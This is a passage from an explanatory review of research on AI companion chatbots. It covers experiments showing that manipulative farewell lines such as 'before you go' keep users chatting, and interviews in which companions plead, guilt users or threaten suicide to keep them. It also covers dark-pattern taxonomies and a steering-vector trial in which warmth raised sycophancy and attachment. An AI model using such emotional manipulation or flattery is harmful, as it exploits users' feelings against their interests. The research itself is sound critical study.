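To test whether the tactics work, the team built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and paid people $3 to chat with it for 15 minutes. The software then told them the required time was over and had them choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie's reply depended on their randomly assigned group. The control group got a friendly goodbye that wished them a peaceful day. Each of the other five groups got a line based on a different tactic from the audit. The experiment left out only one of the audit's tactics, ignoring the goodbye.

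Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them 17 cents for each extra minute but did not tell them beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money. The table shows what the average participant did after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds in the chat | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
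| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five messages outperformed the friendly goodbye on every measure. The Harvard Gazette reported that all six tactics worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth.

The study is best known for the claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement "up to 14x". That number comes from the message counts in the last row. People shown the fear-of-missing-out message sent 3.60 messages after the goodbye, and the control group sent 0.23. The difference, 3.37, is 14.7 times the control group's figure. The ratio is so large mainly because the control group sent so few messages, about one for every four people. The same farewell kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds, and their messages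 averaged about five words.

As a rough estimate, if each tactic added as many seconds on the five apps as it did with Jessie in the experiment, and appeared as often as it did in the audit, the average goodbye would take about 15 seconds longer. That is a short delay for one evening, but nobody has measured whether it recurs every night, or how often users who stay for one more message end up back in a long conversation.

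The comparison with a friendly goodbye also exaggerates the effect of manipulation. The fear-of-missing-out message was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and users had to reply to learn what it was, while the control message gave them nothing to answer. A harmless question about dinner might also have kept people for a minute, but no group in the experiment received a question like that.

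### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After leaving the chat, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, a statistical method that checks whether the reply changed a feeling and whether people who had more of that feeling then stayed longer or wrote more. If both are true, the feeling may explain part of the reply's effect.

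Curiosity met both conditions for the fear-of-missing-out line on time spent, messages sent and words written. Anger met them for all five lines, but only on messages and words, which fits people who send an angry reply and then leave. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The neglect line seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next.

The finding about enjoyment matters most, because people who stay longer for pleasure gain something from the delay, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the lines prolong conversations. Only the reply people read was randomized, not how they felt about it. They also gave their ratings after the extra conversation, so some who had stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious.

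The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote at least once more. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, 31% out of curiosity and 15% with irritation or discomfort. Some comforted Jessie when it pleaded with them. After Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

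Unlike the desktop computer in Heyselaar's study, Jessie was often treated politely, perhaps because it had a name and claimed to be hurt. But the 43% excludes everyone who closed the chat without replying, so politeness was less common among participants as a whole.

### Acquaintance and the cost to the company

In the next experiment, 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got the friendly goodbye or the fear-of-missing-out line. The line worked equally well after both. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that no one should feel immune, since the tactics work on ordinary people after five minutes. His claim goes further than the data, which are group averages that a few people chatting for the full ten minutes can raise substantially. The experiment does show that the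 curiosity tactic works without an emotional bond, but 15 minutes is too short to form much of one, so it could not test what a bond would add.

The last experiment was prompted partly by a participant who posted Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called it clingy and compared it to their former partners. The team then asked 1,137 people to imagine using a fictional companion app and to read one of the farewells. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 60 after the pressure to respond, 70 after the neglect line and 74 after the restraint. It averaged 43 after the fear-of-missing-out line, which is not reliably different from the neutral goodbye. That line also made people no more likely than the neutral goodbye did to speak badly of the app or to think someone should sue the company.

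The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also the one they blamed the company for least. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting such manipulation. However, participants in the experiment rated all five lines, including the one about missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. This suggests that they noticed the manipulation in that line but did not mind it enough to want to leave. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This is some reason to teach users to recognize the tactic.

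These were only stated intentions about an app that nobody had used. But Chai's 30-day test also showed that time spent and return visits are different targets. A company that judged its farewell messages by both measures would probably drop the ones in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and keep the ones that mention a selfie.

### Whether companies intend it

Nothing in the audit or the experiments shows that a company instructed its chatbot to keep users from leaving, and the researchers leave open whether training, instructions or accident produced the messages. The audit weakly suggests that companies had not optimized replies to farewells to keep users longer. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, appeared in only about 6% of farewells on the five apps, while the two least effective, premature exit and emotional neglect, appeared in about 13% and 8%. A company that had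 tested these replies the way Chai tested its scorers should have used the most effective tactic more often than the other two. A language model playing a devoted partner could also produce "You're leaving already?" without any instruction, because people in novels and films say such things.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices against their own interest. On a website, somebody had to decide to make the "decline" button small and grey, but a chatbot's wording comes from a model that no designer fully controls. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, counts a pattern as dark whether or not anyone intended it. Joshi and colleagues also argue that differences between platforms point to the companies' design choices, even where a particular line came from the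 model.

The gap between PolyBuzz's 59% and Flourish's zero supports them up to a point. It shows that a chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but a wellness app has little reason to play a jealous lover, and some users of the other apps may want one. Whether a company intended these messages also matters less once it knows about them. It can test its own product in an afternoon, as the researchers did from outside, and if it finds such messages and leaves them in, it has chosen to keep them.

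### Companions that appear to need care

None of the participants in these experiments had used Jessie before, and they said goodbye because they were instructed to. They were also paid by the task, so they may have left sooner to start the next one. The study has circulated as a working paper since 2025, and no other team appears to have repeated its experiments. Evidence about people in long relationships with a chatbot comes from interviews, and it suggests that guilt matters more than it did in these experiments.

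*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared extracts from their chats. Participants had used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Maoxiang, as well as general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT.

Several users ended up looking after the chatbot. A woman who used Maoxiang told her companion each morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it, and she kept swearing that she did. A man complained to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He dropped the subject and asked what was worrying it. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess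 everything".

The worst case involved a character on Character.AI that another user had based on a figure with a mental illness from a novel. The character called the woman dating him an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he was not real, but it frightened her enough that she is afraid to try such a relationship again.

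Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and also wrote to people who had posted about their relationships, so their interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is. Participants also described real comfort. One felt less lonely on a trip because her companion pretended to know the town, and the Replika that made its user doubt her decision had also encouraged her to go out and talk to people. Still, the interviews suggest that guilt matters more than the experiments might imply. In the experiments, Jessie's plea that it existed solely for the user was the least effective of the five lines, and guilt played no measurable part. De Freitas's team had expected little guilt after a single short chat, whereas someone who has said good morning to the same character for a year has more reason to feel guilty.

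People felt drawn to care for machines before chatbots existed. Karpas begins with the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. People hurried to feed it even though they knew it was a toy. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said that such objects press our "evolutionary buttons", because when a thing seems to need care, we respond as though we had a relationship with it.

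De Freitas makes a similar argument in a May 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. He points out that companion apps, usually discussed for the comfort they give, also appear to need comfort, so a user may stay for the chatbot's sake. The summary mentions a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people in their lives. If that is typical, a pleading farewell from Replika affects users in a way that Jessie's could not. Testing this properly would mean sending such farewells to people who are already attached, which a university ethics board might well refuse, though a company could do it with an ordinary A/B test.

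### Notifications, streaks and affection scores

Notifications can reach users who have already left the app, which farewell messages cannot do. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had told her Character.AI companion about her boyfriend, and its replies became so jealous that she began to call him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting his city, messages from the companion appeared on her phone, asking why she was "with a person and not me right now" and adding, "I could be better."

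A model can produce a jealous reply by accident, but it can't send a notification unless the company has built a feature that lets it message users first. That feature is deliberate, even if nobody chose the wording of a particular message. Streaks, which reward people for using an app on consecutive days, are also deliberate. Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week, and they can spend such rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion, or on changing its personality. Affection scores turn the relationship into a game. Ani, an animated companion from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an affection score, as do the characters in Enjoy-AI Town.

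These features are not always harmful. Language-learning apps also use streaks, and many of their users welcome the push. Joshi and colleagues accept that such features can serve users who know what they are for and can turn them off. Streaks affect users differently in a companion app, because missing a day can feel like neglecting someone who was waiting.

Joshi and colleagues list 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. They collected patterns that researchers had described in websites, games, robots and social media, removed those that made no sense in a conversation, and looked for examples of the rest. The patterns fall into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, engagement at the expense of the user's autonomy, false social and emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. Farewell tactics are listed under "playing on emotion", in the group on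 false social and emotional connection. In one example, an app called Cute AI sent a departing user a message begging them not to "leave cruelly".

The list is useful for spotting designs that deserve a test, but Joshi and colleagues did not test any of the 37 on users. Some entries are also speculative. One is variable rewards, the unpredictable prizes that keep people at slot machines. California's lawmakers considered banning them in companion chatbots but dropped the idea. A chatbot's replies always vary somewhat, and a company could make them vary more, but no one knows whether that would hold people's attention or just annoy them. Another is targeting users at vulnerable moments, for example with advertisements. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that any company does this, though Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that training a chatbot on users' approval could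 lead to it.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps' features, cites an earlier study in which Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek classed the tone of manipulative chatbot language as "pushy", "mothering" or "passive-aggressive". This helps explain why people react so differently to the farewell tactics. "No, you're not going" is openly pushy, but the offer of a selfie has none of the three tones and could pass for friendliness.

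### Teasers and follow-up questions

General-purpose assistants seldom plead with users to stay, but they often end an answer with a reason to continue. Joshi and colleagues observe that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude frequently close with a follow-up question or a suggested next step. More recently, the assistants have added teasers, as when ChatGPT hints at further information and writes, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is." Joshi and colleagues compare this to the endless scroll of a social media feed. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive dark patterns, has a category for this called "interaction padding", which covers wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions.

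De Freitas's experiments offer indirect evidence for only one of these hooks, the teaser. Like "one more thing", which was by far the most effective farewell line in those experiments, the teaser withholds something and invites the user to write back for it. The situations differ, because a person who asks ChatGPT about a recipe has not said goodbye and may want the extra tip. But if the comparison holds, products with far more users than any companion app use a close variant of the subtlest farewell tactic.

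Follow-up questions are harder to judge, since good listeners ask them too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu et al., 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The study sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they expressed and chatbots' replies by type, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Character.AI's responses varied, while Replika consistently asked questions and kept the focus on the user's feelings.

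A lonely person might find Replika's manner the kindest of the three, but it is also the most likely to keep the conversation going. Counting questions cannot distinguish kindness from prolonging the conversation. The companion's response when the user has had enough is more informative. In one of Chen and Hiniker's extracts, a man told his companion, which ran on xAI's Grok, that its words had made him feel better. It asked him whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief", and offered to sweet-talk him for a while, saying it had all the time in the world for him. Its first question about his mood had helped him, but by this point he needed little more help.

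### Testing models and testing products

Researchers have tried to turn such judgements into benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts for comparing language models. *DarkBench* (2025) measures several dark patterns, including sycophancy, bias towards the developer's own brand, and user retention. It leaves out confirmshaming, which means making people feel bad about declining something, and describes it as difficult to measure because chatbots "rarely use emotional manipulation" of that sort.

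Within months, De Freitas's team found emotional manipulation in more than a third of farewells on five popular apps. The two results are compatible, because a benchmark normally tests a model by itself, while the audit tested finished products. Adding a persona or a scorer like Chai's can make even a model that behaves well by itself pressure users to stay. A company that builds its companion on a model with a good benchmark score still has to check how the character responds when a user says goodbye.

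## A month-long trial of warm and distant chatbots

De Freitas's experiments with Jessie were too short for people to become attached to a chatbot or bored with one. In the spring of 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran a longer trial in which about 2,000 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some got a warm chatbot that acted like a would-be friend, and others got a distant one that acted like a tool. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the warm chatbots lost much of their early advantage in appeal, while people grew sadder about parting from them. The trial tests the conflict between what users want now and what is good for them later, which was described in the earlier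 paper on socioaffective alignment, also led by Hannah Rose Kirk.

### Steering a model's warmth

The trial needed a way to vary the chatbots' warmth by measured amounts. A system prompt was not reliable enough, because a user can undo it by typing "act more like a tool". It is also hard to know how much warmer "very friendly" will make a model than "fairly friendly".

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to traits of the reply, such as how formal it is. A steering vector is one such direction, stored as a list of numbers. The researchers multiply it by a number they choose, λ (lambda), and add it to the activations at one layer:

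new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the software adds the full vector, which makes the model seek a relationship with the user, and at 0.5 it adds half. At −1 it subtracts the full vector, which makes the model cold and formal.

To find the right direction, the team had three language models write about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a distant reply to the same message. The warm replies might joke, express emotions, claim life experiences or confide in the user. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it made warm replies more likely and distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. In simplified form, the program tried to increase this quantity:

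log (steered ÷ unsteered probability of the warm reply) − log (steered ÷ unsteered probability of the distant reply)

If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves the probability of the distant one, the result is log 2 − log ½ = log 4. A vector that changes neither probability would score zero.

This method requires access to a model's activations, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. They compared the vector with prompts that asked for equivalent levels of warmth, and had another model grade the replies on a 10-point scale. Each increase of 1 in λ raised the grade by 2.39 points. The equivalent change in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, grades for the model using the vector moved by less than 0.25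 points, while those for the prompted models moved by about 4.

Llama without the vector also complied with such requests. The trial's main comparisons are therefore between warm and distant versions, excluding the ordinary one at λ = 0. This makes the effects look larger than they would in a comparison with an ordinary chatbot, and few companies sell a deliberately cold one.

The vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably also got more agreement and flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied warm wording and approval separately, and found that the wording made no difference to how people judged a quarrel. The month-long trial cannot separate the two, so some of the effects attributed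 to warmth may come from flattery.

### Who talked to what

The team recruited UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics, which people chose from a menu covering health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policies with a chatbot that argued in favour. Half the chatbots received summaries of their earlier conversations with the participant, and the rest started afresh each day.

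Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after each one, and on Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session and filled in a follow-up survey about a month later. Everyone earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completed weeks.

### Fading appeal and growing attachment

The table shows how far the average rating for the two warm versions exceeded that for the two distant ones.

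| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm minus distant |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Chatbot is engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Chatbot is helpful, average over the month | +0.22 (not a reliable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| Feeling that the chatbot understands | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.83 |
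| Chatbot is more a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

The warm chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank by 62% over 20 conversations. Only about half of this was due to people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose rating fell by 0.17 points per conversation, because the distant chatbots' rating also rose by 0.19 points per conversation as people got used to them. A company that compares two versions in single conversations therefore measures the appeal of warmth when it is greatest. Training on short-term approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, has this weakness. People never found the warm chatbots more useful than the distant ones, even at the start.

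To measure separation distress, participants rated each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Warm chatbots raised agreement by 6.04 points compared with distant ones. This difference is modest, and the average participant neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed. Distress also rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with warm chatbots, but most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid activity that 93% of them said they enjoyed. The lost pay could explain part of the general rise, but not the gap between warm and distant chatbots, because both groups earned the same.

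Participants felt better understood by warm chatbots than by distant ones, but this feeling fell in every group, and fell faster with the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues find this pattern more troubling than the loss of novelty, which also happens in good human relationships. Friends usually come to understand each other better as the excitement fades, whereas these participants felt less understood.

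On the last day of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to stay, unpaid, and say goodbye to their chatbot. About 44% accepted, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9). But on average, people said goodbye to warm chatbots no more often than to distant ones. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, though the coldest also got many. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

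This behavioural test therefore only partly supports the Friday ratings. Some of the goodbyes were surely good manners, of the kind Nass and his colleagues studied. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which suggests that manners do not fully explain the goodbyes. However, the team did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session group, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

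### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Most of these effects did not keep growing as λ increased. People found the chatbot at λ = 0.5 the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most inclined to see it as a friend. The version at λ = 1 scored lower on all three. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or describes a childhood it cannot have had, may put people off in a similar way. Belief that AI really is conscious was an exception and rose steadily with λ.

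The trial tested only five doses, so the peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It may also be higher for people who choose a companion app because they want romance or drama. For the general public, though, the result changes which products deserve attention. A character that begs users to stay is easy to spot and annoys many of them, as De Freitas's last experiment showed. A pleasantly warm assistant may create more attachment in more people, and its replies don't draw complaints on Reddit.

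### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, as when people return to a café they enjoy, but people can also want something without liking it. Some smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy, and many people reach for their phone without expecting to find anything good on it. Addiction is the extreme case, in which people pursue something despite the harm it does them.

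Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress. They estimated whether each measure rose or fell for each person over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more but want it less, while 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which the team regards as a sign that dependency is forming.

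This last pattern was more common with warm chatbots. Of 100 people who use a warm chatbot for a month, about 25 would show it, compared with about 21 of 100 who use a distant one. The team expressed this difference as a "number needed to harm" of 23. This measure, from medicine, is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected, here by using a warm chatbot instead of a distant one.

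Companion apps combine warmth with personal conversation, so the team also compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a distant one. The number needed to harm fell to 11, which implies shares of roughly 27% and 18%. The statistical evidence for this larger gap is also stronger.

"Harm" is too strong a word for what the team counted, because the classification is based only on whether ratings rose or fell. It groups people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly with people who are severely dependent. About a fifth of the people with a chatbot built to avoid relationships also fitted the pattern, which suggests that it partly reflects fading novelty and regret that the study was ending. Warm chatbots also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall. Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, and because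 participants could not open the chatbot whenever they liked, the trial could not record whether people in this group would have used it more.

### No gain in health

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after a distant one, by 2.53 points out of 100, but the difference shrank over the month. To look for lasting effects, the researchers gave participants standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

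Warmth changed neither emotional nor social health. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). The difference in social health was 0.04, with a margin of 0.06. These margins rule out all but very small benefits or harms for the average person over a month. Ibrahim and colleagues, who varied flattery instead of warmth, also found no difference in emotional well-being after three weeks.

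The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed their feelings and personal problems ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. They also came to rely on the chatbot more, and the gap in reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session, to see whether the emotional conversations did harm or merely failed to help. Those who debated policy were 0.09 standard deviations ahead of the single-session group, while those who discussed emotions were level with it. The team suggests that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

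The comparison between people who had one session and people who had a month of them is the weakest in the study, because it did not randomly assign people to those two groups. Daily paid work with interesting arguments might also cheer people up, even if a chatbot doesn't supply the arguments. The paper also gives a range of 0.08 to 0.25 around its estimate of 0.09, which is lopsided enough to suggest a misprint. No randomly chosen group went without a chatbot for the month. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a warm general-purpose chatbot is no better for people than a distant one, but much weaker evidence about whether either is better than none. It did not test chatbots designed for therapy.

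### Friends, tools and conscious machines

The largest effect in the table was on how people saw their chatbot. Participants rated it on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". Warmth moved the average 14.48 points towards friend, though it stayed on the tool side. Most of this shift had happened by the first Friday.

Warm chatbots also changed beliefs about AI in general. Participants answered questions about whether AI systems are actually conscious, have emotions and are hurt by insults. Their combined score was 4.93 points higher if they had spent the month with a warm chatbot, although most participants still thought AI is not conscious. People who had only a single session showed no such difference a month later.

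Everyone in the trial knew they were talking to an AI, but a month of friendly conversation still changed some participants' ideas of what an AI is.

### What the result on memory means

Chatbots that remembered earlier conversations were no more engaging or likeable than those that forgot them, and had no effect on health. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot towards "friend" by only 2.98 points, a fifth of the effect of warmth. Participants did notice the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember past conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory on and 33.0 with it off. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one were more likely to think it remembered them, by 13.2 points, so a friendly manner may be enough to make people feel known.

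The null result suggests that making a chatbot forget its users would do little to limit attachment in the first month, and that making it less warm would do more. A trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT also found null effects for voice, another feature that might be expected to deepen a bond.

The result is weaker evidence about how companies use memory to bring people back. The chatbots in this trial could not send a notification like the one Leo got in the evening, asking whether the manager had apologised. Four weeks of short conversations also could not create the shared history that a Replika user has after several years, which might hurt far more to lose.

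### The warmth of ordinary chatbots

Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to find out where existing products fall on the scale. They had GPT-4.1 grade how much each reply sought a relationship, from 1 to 10, and the average grade rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with λ = 0.28.

The team describes 0.28 as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but it is only slightly nearer to 0.5 than to 0, and the margin of error runs from 0.22 to 0.39. The grades also come from single replies generated without a companion app's system prompt, which could make the same model much warmer. The upward trend is more informative than the exact position. If it continued after 2025, typical assistants have moved towards the point where people in the trial became most attached.

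Many assistants now let users choose a warmer or cooler tone. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 74.8% of those who used chatbots at least weekly kept the default tone. The company's choice of default therefore determines how warm the chatbot is for most of its users.

### How many people use AI for company

Before the trial began, its 2,028 participants answered questions about their use of AI. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have done so. Among those who had used AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose assistants, by far the most common choice, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship, or about 2% of all participants. A chart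 in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the 68% and 5% are shares of this group, not of all participants.

Estimates vary widely with the question asked. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly chatbot users, or about 21% of all respondents, sought personal or emotional support at least occasionally. In the same survey, 20.2% of respondents said they had tried an AI companion at least once, ten times the share among the trial's participants. Many of them may have tried one out of curiosity and would not call that companionship. In a third UK survey, of 750 people, the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, reported that nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, a stricter criterion than having used it once in a year.

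The two larger surveys probably overstate use, because both recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In Enock and Margetts' sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. It still seems safe to say that a substantial minority of British adults have turned to AI for support, mostly to products that weren't marketed to them as companions.

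### Attachment, addiction and later trials

A month of paid conversations with Llama is a limited guide to ordinary use of companion apps. The model was far smaller than the leading ones even in 2025, and a more capable model might stay interesting for longer or express warmth more tactfully. The payments kept people talking on days when they might otherwise have skipped a conversation or quit. Nearly all the outcomes are participants' own ratings, and averages over the general population may hide serious effects on a few vulnerable people. Participants could press a button to report harm during every conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about the trial, but it doesn't show that someone who talks to a chatbot alone for hours every night is safe.

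*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists four signs of a person's emotional tie to a robot, to be checked before classifying the relationship. The person seeks contact voluntarily, feels distress at a real interruption and says that the relationship matters to them, and the relationship outlasts its novelty, which takes at least a few weeks. The trial had a real ending, but its conversations were scheduled and paid for, and it stopped at about the point when novelty normally wears off. It therefore doesn't show whether participants had formed even this kind of tie, and the "markers of attachment" that Kirk and colleagues report do not establish attachment itself.

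AISI studied how people who use a companion app by choice reacted when it became unavailable. It examined posts in a Reddit forum for Character.AI during an outage on 10 June, when posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some asked one another for support. The surge cannot show how many users were distressed, because those who weren't bothered by the outage had little reason to post.

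Researchers disagree about whether any of this is addiction. The published summary of *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by AISI researcher Gausen, describes "addiction-like patterns" in the institute's long-term studies. In the trial's own paper, Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. They note that a larger dose usually strengthens dependence in addiction, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off, and its users' health did not decline. They think displacement may be a better description, meaning that heavy use takes time from sleep, exercise or friends. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, December 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural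 addiction.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with steered models. Other trials have also found little lasting benefit from chatbot companionship, but less evidence that it is habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

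According to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), researchers led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 first-year students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a highly supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and those who used the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

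## The OpenAI and MIT study of heavy ChatGPT use

The month-long trial of warm and distant chatbots limited participants to short daily conversations, so it could not show how people fare when they talk to a chatbot for hours. Two studies released together by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 come closer to showing this. One was a trial in which people could use ChatGPT as much as they liked beyond a daily minimum. The other analysed real ChatGPT conversations, including those of some of its heaviest users. OpenAI employees worked on both studies, so the company was studying its own product.

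### A trial with nine groups

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises it alongside the analysis of real conversations. Participants got a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. System prompts made the neutral voice more professional and distant than ChatGPT's usual one, and the engaging voice livelier.

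The researchers also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", and others got a practical one, for example about budgeting. The rest talked about whatever they liked. Combining the three forms with the three kinds of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people each. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

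Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Fang and colleagues report in the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

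The null result does not rule out a difference between the forms of the chatbot. About 330 people used each form, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations but often too few to detect a smaller one. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study. If those who disliked their assigned voice were more likely to quit, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. People assigned a voice could also type to the chatbot. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they missed any change before then.

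The text version's replies contained more emotional cues than those of either the neutral or the engaging voice, so it was not an emotionally neutral baseline. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socializing less with other people, and either change might have happened without ChatGPT.

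Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT the most, more were in the group with the engaging voice and no set topic than in any other. This hints that design may affect how much people use it. But that 10% is only about 98 people spread over nine groups, so the pattern is weak evidence, though worth testing again.

### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

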